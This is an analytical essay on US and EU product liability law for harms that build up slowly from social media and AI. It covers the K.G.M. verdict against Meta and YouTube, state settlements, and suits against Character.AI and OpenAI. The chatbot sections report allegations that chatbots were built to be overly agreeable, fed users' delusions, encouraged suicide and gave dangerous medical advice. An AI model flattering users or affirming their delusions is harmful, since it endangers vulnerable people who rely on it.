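The companies tried to end the case before trial, and Google argued that the questions of causation were "undeniably complex". In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl agreed that they were complex and said that this was why a jury had to answer them. K.G.M. had testified that Instagram's infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kara Bagot, one of the ten experts, was ready to testify that such features can cause this kind of harm. K.G.M.'s mother had learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter started using the apps, and said she would never have given her a phone if she had known earlier.

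K.G.M.'s illness had other possible causes. Ranked Brief (2026), a small website that credits NBC, reports that the defence pointed to abuse in her childhood and to medical records that did not mention an addiction to YouTube. Meta maintained that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". But abuse and Instagram could both have contributed. An already unhappy child may be more likely to use an app compulsively and may suffer more from it.

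The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Under California's standard definition, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. Jurors must still think it more likely than not that the conduct contributed, so weak evidence is still a problem. But they can combine general research with what they learn about one person's life, and they do not need a relative risk above 2.

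After more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026. Many reports describe the verdict as a finding that the platforms are addictive or defective, but neither word appears in the questions that jurors answered. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, and on the same court's *Verdict Form* for YouTube, they answered yes to all seven questions. They found that:

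- the company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and this was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.;
- it knew, or should have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize this;
- it failed to warn adequately when a reasonable company would have done so, and this was also a substantial factor in causing her harm.

Jurors did not have to specify which feature had harmed the claimant, which illness it had caused or when. This helps claimants whose condition worsened over many years. But other claimants can't tell from the verdict whether infinite scroll, autoplay or something else persuaded the jury.

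Ten of the twelve jurors supported the finding that the companies' designs were a substantial factor, and California requires only nine. The jury set K.G.M.'s compensation at $3 million and made Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed punitive damages, extra money meant to punish a defendant (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Meta therefore owes a total of $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. English judges divided asbestos damages mainly by length of exposure, but a jury does not have to explain its percentages. Letting a jury choose them is practical when many products contribute to a harm and nobody can measure their effects, though two juries could easily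 reach different figures on the same facts.

Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from the claimant's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her finding that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A week later, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had also appealed.

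### Design, content and Section 230

The appeals will probably depend less on K.G.M.'s health than on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. If one user posts a video that encourages another to starve herself, the platform is generally not liable for hosting it or failing to remove it.

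Claimants avoid this law by suing over the platform's design. Kuhl accepted the distinction, holding that a company is not liable for allowing harmful posts but can be liable if its design draws a child into compulsive use that harms the child. In her June ruling, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

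Meta replied that the trial evidence had repeatedly tied the plaintiff's problems to what she watched, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. The companies had similarly argued before the trial that nobody loses sleep over a blank screen. Kuhl answered that this was the wrong test, because harmful posts may be a but-for cause of an injury and the design can still be another. To show how jurors separate causes, she described a woman who is too depressed to leave the house after her employer unlawfully fires her during her divorce. A jury has to decide how much of her depression the employer should pay for.

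Kuhl's legal answer is convincing, but one of her inferences from the science is weaker. She reasoned that studies finding harm without looking at any particular type of content tend to suggest that universal design features cause the harm. But a study that did not record what children watched cannot rule out that a minority of videos caused most of the harm. A better test would be to switch off autoplay or infinite scroll for a random half of users, keep the available videos the same, and compare the two groups' health. The companies are well placed to run such experiments.

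The companies also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can count as its own expression. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s lawsuit would force it to change how it arranges other people's speech. Kuhl disagreed because endless scroll affects how users behave whatever the posts contain, so it does not resemble an editor's selection.

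Legal scholars disagree about whether courts can maintain this distinction. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* quotes one who compares social media to a slot machine that buzzes in its owner's pocket and starts the next round by itself. He thinks Section 230 has little to do with a claim that a company should never have built such a feature. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, considers the distinction unstable. He also warns, in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, that redesigning platforms could harm people who benefit from them and who "didn't have any voice in the trial". This is a fair criticism of deciding a product's design through one person's lawsuit. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, argues that K.G.M.'s lawyers dodged both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating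 the platforms as defective goods.

The judges differ on which features plaintiffs can sue over. Kuhl let K.G.M. sue over infinite scroll. In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that school districts could not base a claim on infinite scroll, algorithms that encourage addictive use or the timing of notifications. They could sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls, the lack of optional time limits and obstacles to deleting an account. She did not rule out a claim that the companies should have warned people about addictive features, including those they could not be liable for building.

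### What a school district knew, and when

Breathitt County, a rural school district in Kentucky, sued the companies in 2023 for negligence and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community as a whole). It wanted them to pay for the staff time and other resources it had spent on pupils' compulsive use of social media. Kentucky's time limits are one year for negligence and five for nuisance. The companies argued that both limits had passed because the harm began in the 2015–16 school year. The district installed a filter to block social media in 2016, and its superintendent testified that from 2017 he spent about a fifth of his working time on related problems.

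Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (9 February 2026). She applied Kentucky's discovery rule, which she traced to a 1979 case against the asbestos maker Johns-Manville. The companies said that Kentucky's highest court had since limited the rule to latent injuries, latent illnesses and professional malpractice, but she read a 2024 decision as showing that the rule was broader.

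The judge then held that the companies had confused content with design. A superintendent who deals daily with the consequences of what pupils post may know nothing about age checks or parental controls. The companies had to prove that the claim was late, and they had no evidence that the district knew, or could have known, of the design defects and the damage they caused.

This ruling is very helpful to people whose harms appear slowly, because it separates knowing that a product is causing trouble from knowing that someone designed it badly. It is also generous, since a school that sees children unable to put their phones down has some reason to suspect the product. In England, where the time limit can start before a claimant knows that the conduct was unlawful, a defendant would say that the district knew enough by 2017. American companies could also rely on news reports in later cases.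 The *Wall Street Journal* published Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls in September 2021, and a judge might expect a school to have asked questions after that.

The companies also argued that the district's evidence mostly concerned smartphones or social media in general, so the district could not show that any one platform had caused its losses. They cited a case in which a woman encountered fragrances more than 16,000 times in about eighteen months but mostly could not identify the products. She lost because she had no evidence against any particular manufacturer. Gonzalez Rogers found the district's position stronger. Its pupils used all the platforms, which were the five most popular among teenagers, and the district had evidence that each platform had the same kinds of defect. Under Kentucky law, a cause need not be the only or even the main one, and claimants may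 prove it with circumstantial evidence. Dividing the blame among the companies was a job for the jury.

Her reasoning on age checks shows how many steps such a claim involves. The companies knew that children under 13 were using their platforms. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth-graders, who are about 11 or 12, said they checked social media every couple of minutes. A jury could infer that proper age checks would have kept many of these children off the platforms, that the children would then have used social media less compulsively, and that school staff would have spent less time on the consequences. Each step is plausible, but a defendant could dispute any of them, for example by arguing that some children would have lied about their age and others would have found another distraction.

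The companies' own records on parental controls and time limits helped the district. Only 0.38% of young people's Instagram accounts were enrolled in parental controls. Meta projected that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its screen-time limit tool, which they had to switch on themselves. The enforced rest feature in the Chinese version of TikTok, which the company did not offer Americans, is useful evidence that a safer design was possible.

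The amount of the district's loss is harder to prove. It claimed $62,330 for items such as phone storage and monitoring software, and $2,183 for property damaged in a TikTok challenge. More than 97% of its claim, between $2.2 million and $3 million, was for staff time. To estimate this, its experts asked teachers how many minutes of a typical day they had lost to social media at various points since 2014. Few people can remember that accurately after ten years. Gonzalez Rogers did not require the district to separate losses caused by features it could sue over from losses caused by other features. Her order allowed the claims to go to a jury but did not establish that the district should win.

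### What the states won

States have an easier task than K.G.M. because they can sue over a company's conduct without proving that it made a particular person ill. The day before her verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports. The case was largely about Meta's failure to protect children from sexual exploitation, although the state also accused it of harming their mental health. Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico counts penalties by violation, so the total reflects how often Meta broke the law rather than how much harm each child suffered.

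New Mexico also sued for public nuisance. In that part of the case, a judge, without a jury, can order a company to change its practices or pay to repair the damage. Such a remedy could suit slow harms from AI, because the money can fund treatment or prevention before anyone has identified each victim. It also carries a risk for defendants, because a court may have to estimate the cost of repairing a problem with many causes.

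Tennessee's case against Meta went to trial in late July 2026. The state's attorney general told jurors that Meta's own researchers had found harm to teenagers but that a public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). A federal trial of other states' claims started on 18 August. Both trials ended when Meta agreed to settle with 51 attorneys general, representing most states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (Hall, 2026) reports the end of the Tennessee case.

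Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion including Texas. The deal still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it on 26 August in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It covers several features that Gonzalez Rogers had barred school districts from suing over.

| Feature | Whether school districts could sue over it | What Meta agreed to for users under 18 |
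|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Yes | Detect users under 18 and remove those under 13 |
| Parental controls | Yes | Better tools for supervision |
| Default daily time limit | No | Two hours, unless a parent lifts it |
| Blocks at certain times of day | No | No use from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Timing of notifications | No | None by default at night or during school hours |
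| Algorithms that encourage addictive use | No | The option of a feed that is not personalized |

A settlement can therefore change designs that a court might not have been able to penalize. Meta also accepted an independent auditor. The daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree to similar terms. This condition reduces the risk that children move to a competitor.

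But the payment goes to states rather than to the young people who became ill. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, and its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. The settlement sets the money aside for purposes such as preventing or treating harm to young people's mental health. Someone in K.G.M.'s position would still have to sue for her own losses.

### The second Los Angeles trial

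The defendants in the next bellwether trial in Los Angeles settled before opening statements. TikTok and Google had already settled when Meta did so on 30 October 2026, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with two teenage claimants on 2 November (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026), two days before opening statements were due (Kitson, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026).

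K.G.M.'s case therefore remains the only one from the Los Angeles group to end in a verdict. If 3,000 claimants each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion, about as much as Meta alone agreed to pay the states. That total is not a reliable forecast, because K.G.M. started using the platforms unusually young, two jurors disagreed, and an appeal court could overturn the result. Her case shows that a claimant with many possible causes of illness can win, but not how often that would happen. The settlements reveal little about the strength of the other claims, since a company may settle to avoid a sympathetic claimant or more days of testimony about its internal documents.

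### AI systems that write their own output

Section 230 should be a much weaker defence for a chatbot company. The law covers information that someone else provided, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model, even if a user's question prompted it. A federal appeals court has already gone further in a case about a girl called Nylah, who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. Daily Journal explains that the court held TikTok's algorithm to be the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar the claims. If recommending another person's video counts as the company's own speech, writing a reply surely does. This is less clear when an AI search tool mostly repeats what other websites contain.

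The same reasoning could strengthen the companies' free speech defence. Kuhl could treat infinite scroll as separate from the posts it displays, but a user who blames a chatbot for encouraging her delusion is complaining about its words. Her lawyers could follow the social media cases by focusing on how the company built the product, such as training that rewarded agreement or the lack of a limit on conversation length. But the less their case relies on the chatbot's words, the harder it may be to show what harmed her.

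Chatbot claimants could also lose the benefit of the Breathitt ruling on time limits. The school district had extra time because knowing about harmful posts did not mean knowing about bad design. But a chatbot's words come from the company's design, so a defendant could argue that a user who realized her conversations were making her ill already knew about the defect. She could answer that she is suing over the company training its model to agree with her, which she had no way of knowing about. A court that followed Gonzalez Rogers might accept that, but the argument fits a chatbot less naturally than a platform full of other people's posts.

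Much of the reasoning about causation also applies to AI. Under *Garner*, an expert could testify about AI before the research is complete if she dealt honestly with the studies that found no harm. A plaintiff who had used three chatbots could rely on the Breathitt order if she used each of them heavily and all three had the same defect. She would need to show only that each product contributed to her illness.

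The findings about warnings would help adults less. The jurors in Los Angeles had to consider dangers to minors that users would not recognize. A company that sells software to hospitals could argue that a radiologist should know that skills fade without practice. The radiologist could reply that the company was better able to find out how quickly they fade. She would then have to show that a warning would have made a difference. K.G.M.'s mother could have refused to buy her daughter a phone, but a radiologist usually cannot refuse to use the software her hospital has bought. Her best argument might be that the company should have warned the hospital, which could have scheduled regular sessions without AI.

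## The lawsuits over chatbots

K.G.M. had used social media for more than ten years when a jury heard her case. People who sue chatbot companies usually allege much faster harm, often within a year of their first conversation. No court seems to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's injury yet. But one federal judge has ruled on questions that would also arise in a lawsuit over slower harm, such as whether a chatbot is a product and whether its replies count as free speech.

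### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and sometimes therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months, felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters and spent more and more time alone. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app and blamed social media.

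If a therapist can suspect the wrong product after a few months, a user who becomes depressed over six years may suspect the wrong one for much longer. English law would not count the therapist's mistake against the user when fixing her date of knowledge, but a long-stop deadline would keep running.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore did not decide what caused Sewell's death. Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused her emotional distress, but let her other claims against the company continue.

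Florida law lets a claimant win without proving carelessness if a defective product injured her, but Character argued that its app was a service. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and people who blamed video games for killings have lost for that reason. But in 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver.

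Conway made the same distinction. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app had no age checks, no way to report problems and no setting to exclude indecent content, and that its chatbots had human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about such features, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She accepted that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, and reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible.

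This reasoning would help an adult less, because an age check would have let her in. She would have to rely on features that affect adults too, such as the human mannerisms. The radiologist's claim fits the ruling better because she objects to software that shows her the answer before she has looked for it, not to ideas.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Character's main defence was the First Amendment. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide. Character also relied on its users' right to receive speech.

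Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, so the company could argue the point again later.

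In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. The criticism is fair because people read a chatbot's replies for their ideas, and a reader's right to receive ideas does not obviously depend on who or what wrote them. But a ruling that the replies are speech would not necessarily end every claim. Judge Kuhl let K.G.M. sue over infinite scroll even though the posts it displayed were speech, and a court could likewise allow a claim over a chatbot's missing warning.

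Conway also allowed a claim that the company should have warned users. She noted that under Florida law, such a claim fails if the claimant already knew of the risk. As reports of delusions and fading skills spread, fewer adults will be able to say they didn't know.

An unjust enrichment claim also survived, over the subscription fees and personal data that Sewell had given the company. Like the Robodebt claims, it does not require proof that anyone became ill. The sums would usually be small, because a subscription cost $9.99 a month and nobody has settled what one user's data are worth.

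### Settlement without a verdict

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms of Garcia's settlement (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

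As a result, no jury weighed the evidence on causation, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products and speech. Other courts may follow her order but do not have to. Eric Goldman, the law professor who doubts the distinction between design and content, warned after the order that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). He could still be right, because a case that survives a motion to dismiss can fail once experts have to explain what caused the harm. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so the next rulings will probably come from cases against OpenAI.

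### How quickly the alleged harms appeared

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, had brought a dozen with other lawyers before filing four more on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California has grouped many of the suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 so that one judge can manage cases that raise similar questions, though each claimant still has to prove her own injury.

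Some of the alleged harms appeared within weeks. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, alleges that over about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. Other alleged harms developed over months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. In another suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT strengthened her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself.

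Some claimants were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His diagnosis does not defeat his claim, because a defendant can be liable for making an illness worse. But he has to distinguish the harm the chatbot caused from the harm his illness would have caused anyway, which is harder for a condition that comes and goes.

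Such an illness can cause financial loss. Hannah Madden, of North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions and encouraged her to quit her job and go into debt. If she proves that ChatGPT caused a psychiatric injury, her lost earnings should not count as pure economic loss.

A third group of claims concerns delayed medical care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung).

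Delayed care may be the easiest of the slower harms to prove. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a lump is harmless, and doctors diagnose it as cancer two years later. Medical research may already show how much a two-year delay lowers his chance of survival, so he would not need a long study of AI users. He would still have to prove that he waited because of the chatbot's answer.

He could still lose if he would probably have been harmed anyway. In 2005 the House of Lords heard the case of a patient whose doctor had carelessly delayed his diagnosis, cutting his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Many American states allow damages for a lost chance in claims against doctors, but a court would have to extend that rule to claims over chatbots.

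Few, if any, of these claimants allege a harm that built up over many years. Lawyers have good reason to start with cases where the harm came quickly, since jurors can more easily connect a death to a conversation from the same week than to a habit that began a decade earlier. Courts will therefore probably decide what counts as a product or as speech well before they decide how someone like the radiologist can prove causation.

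### What the states allege

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The 83-page complaint also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

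On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's courts. Counting Florida's suit, nine courts may decide similar questions separately, and they could disagree.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate human compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as violence, suicide and bad medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix find that the states also cite poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. Those examples are the closest to slow harm, but a state could win on suicide and medical advice without the court considering whether ChatGPT weakens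 anyone's thinking.

Bad tax advice can cause a delayed loss too. A user might follow a wrong answer for several years and discover the mistake only when the tax authority demands the unpaid tax and penalties. Her claim would be fairly simple to prove with the saved answer and the tax bill, but the law on pure economic loss and OpenAI's terms of use would be obstacles. In 2025 those terms told users not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice, and generally capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous year.

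### Why a state need not prove that each user was harmed

Consumer protection law is mainly about what a company tells its customers. Iowa's law, for example, forbids deception in selling a product even if no one was misled or damaged, and Arizona's is similar. The state therefore does not have to prove specific causation, which would mean showing what would have happened to a particular user without the chatbot. For most people with harms that develop slowly, that is the hardest thing to prove.

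A user who sues for deception does not get the same advantage. In Garcia's case, Conway required a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Florida's law also excludes claims for personal injury or death, but Conway let Garcia's deception claim continue.

| | Injury claim by a user | Deception claim by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement or omission | Not required | Required |
| Evidence that the product can cause harm | Required | Usually needed if the company said it was safe |
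| Proof that it harmed a particular user | Required | Not required for penalties |
| Main remedies | Damages | Court orders, penalties and sometimes refunds |
| Who receives the money | The user | Mostly the state |

States cannot easily avoid the question of general causation, because a claim that ChatGPT is safe misleads people only if it is unsafe in some way. For suicide and medical advice, a state can point to actual conversations. For critical thinking, it would need research, and existing studies mostly support the narrower claim that some uses of AI make people learn less over days or weeks.

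American advertising law offers another way to argue the case. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, treats a factual claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it at the time, and several states' courts follow the commission's interpretations. Under this rule, the lack of ten-year studies would count against a company that had promised long-term safety, rather than against the user, as it does in an injury claim. But the rule applies only to claims a company has made or implied. A general statement about safety may not imply anything about a radiologist's skill in 2036, and a state would have a much weaker case against a company that says nothing about long-term effects.

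### What the states could win

The eight states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, which has little to do with injuries to users. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $50,000 per violation.

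For slow harms, court orders may help more than damages. A court can require a change while the effects are still small, before anyone is ill enough to sue. For example, it could require a warning about long sessions or a limit on how far the chatbot agrees with a user's delusions. Tom Urie had no comparable protection, and damages could not restore his lungs after thirty years of breathing dust.

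Civil penalties are a poor measure of injury. Suppose a court finds that a company misled 50,000 parents and sets the penalty at $5,000 for each, or $250 million. If the company's chatbot seriously harmed 50 of their children, that is $5 million per injured child, but the total would be the same if it had harmed none or 500. The injured children's families might receive nothing, because civil penalties usually go into a state's general budget or a consumer-law enforcement fund unless a statute or settlement provides otherwise.

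Refunds would reach users but would rarely cover their losses. Someone who paid $20 a month for five years would get back at most $1,200, and someone who used the free version would get nothing. If a state asks for damages to cover users' illnesses, it will probably have to prove who became ill and why, which a deception claim doesn't otherwise require.

A state's victory could still help private claimants. The state's lawyers might obtain internal documents that one family could not afford to pursue, and some courts would not let the company deny the same deception in a later case. A user who sued would then have to prove only her own harm and its cause. But publicity from the state's case could hurt her, because the company might argue that the publicity had started the time limit for her to sue.

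### What OpenAI says in its defence

OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The company also wants states to regulate the whole industry instead of suing one firm.

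These protections may persuade a judge that new orders are unnecessary. They are a weaker defense against claims about earlier versions, and most do not cover adults. A claimant might use them to show that a safer design was possible all along. California courts allow such evidence in strict product liability claims. They do not allow it to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage companies from fixing their products.

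In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam had used ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibited, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' complaint alleges that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Both sides relied on the same conversations, and OpenAI argued that a full reading of them showed ChatGPT had not caused his death.

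### What chat logs can prove

A chatbot's logs can contain every word of the exposure, with the time of each message and the version of the model. In Brooks's case, they covered about 300 hours over 21 days, including more than a million words from ChatGPT. By contrast, nobody measured how much silica Tom Urie breathed, and Clarence Borel could not tell whose asbestos had made him ill. Even nuclear workers, whose badges recorded radiation, often had gaps in their records.

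Such records settle several disputes that took up years in the asbestos and DES cases. They show which company made the chatbot, how much the person used it and when. They can also show what the company's systems detected and whether anyone acted on it, which bears on negligence. They may also establish the order of events. If a man's first delusional message came after weeks of the chatbot praising his theories, he can answer the objection that he used it heavily because he was already ill.

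That answer is only partial, because the logs usually begin when a person starts using the chatbot. A girl who first types that she feels hopeless in the fourth month may have felt that way for years without telling a chatbot. The logs also don't show what would have happened if she had never used it. She might have recovered, confided in a friend or become just as ill. The but-for test requires a judgment about what would have happened, and experts can read the same million words and disagree about it.

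Logs from many users could help more. Companies often test a new version by giving it to a random group of users while others keep the old one. If 150 of a million people given a more agreeable version developed signs of delusion, compared with 100 of a million who kept the old one, the relative risk would be 1.5. The experiment measures the effect of the design change rather than the effect of using a chatbot at all. That suits a claim about a defective design, because the claimant has to show that the defect harmed her. It also doesn't require a group of people who have never used AI, which is getting hard to find.

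With a relative risk of 1.5, none of the 150 would win on the statistics alone, but some might win with the help of their own logs. If the two versions differed mainly in how readily they endorsed false beliefs, a woman whose chatbot had endorsed her false beliefs every night would have a stronger claim than one who had mostly asked it for recipes. But such experiments usually last weeks, so they would miss harm that takes years to appear.

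Detailed records also help defendants. People tell chatbots about their divorces, their drinking and their medication, and a company can offer any of these as another cause of the harm. If a user typed in her second year that the conversations were making her worse, that message is dated evidence of when she knew of the harm. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) warned of chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Either side could use such a profile in court.

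Users do not always control the records. The Adams estate alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to hand over the son's full chat history, so the estate had to rely on excerpts he had posted online. A living user can usually download her own conversations, but she would have to go through the court to get the company's internal flags or test results.

The radiologist's records have a different gap. Her hospital's system may have stored every mark the software made and every report she signed, but if she always saw the marks first, those files don't show how well she could read a scan alone. If the system had required her to record her own reading before it displayed the marks, it would have measured her unaided skill every working day for ten years.

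## The European product liability law of 2024 and proposals elsewhere

In a European court, the radiologist may be able to ask a judge to make the software company hand over its records. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, provides that right. Like the 1985 law it replaces, the directive makes companies pay for injuries from defective products even if the companies were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. AI systems already on sale by then stay under the old law, at least until their makers change them substantially.

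### Software as a product

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether software was a product under the old law. The 2024 directive names software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It covers both installed and cloud software, whether or not people pay for it. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial app is liable for defects in that software.

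Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed it was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer about a lump is no different. But the software produces that answer, and the directive's recitals (introductory notes that explain its articles) make a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. The user seems to have the better argument, although it is weaker if she complains only that one answer was wrong.

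A claimant can often choose between defendants. If a defective model makes an app unsafe, the app's maker and the model's developer are each liable for the whole damage, and so is the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. This could help the radiologist if the vendor that closed had built its software on another company's model. A company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would have no effect.

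### Illness, lost money and lost skill

The directive covers personal injury, which includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, a doctor should have certified the damage, and it should affect the person's general health and be serious enough to potentially need treatment. Someone with clinical depression meets this test, but someone without a diagnosis probably does not. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Dutch bill does not expressly require medical recognition. Dutch courts may well require it anyway, because member states generally may not give more protection than the directive does.

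The directive covers lost money only if the loss results from an injury or other covered damage, such as damage to property. The man with depression can therefore claim his lost wages, but a job applicant whom software ranks too low for ten years can claim nothing, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes but not for purely financial losses like these.

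The radiologist's lost skill is probably not covered. She has no diagnosis, and retraining is not medical treatment. The directive's recitals refer courts to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has included gaming disorder since 2019 but has no entry for professional skills lost through disuse. She could argue that the directive does not fully define personal injury, and cite the Swedish PFAS ruling, which did not require symptoms. But the court would have to accept that a healthy person was injured because she had become worse at her job.

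She would also have to prove a defect, meaning that the software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. This would be hard to prove if the software finds tumours accurately while its users slowly lose practice, because it does what the hospital bought it to do. It may still help her that a court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, and that a company cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its side effects.

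### Getting evidence from the company

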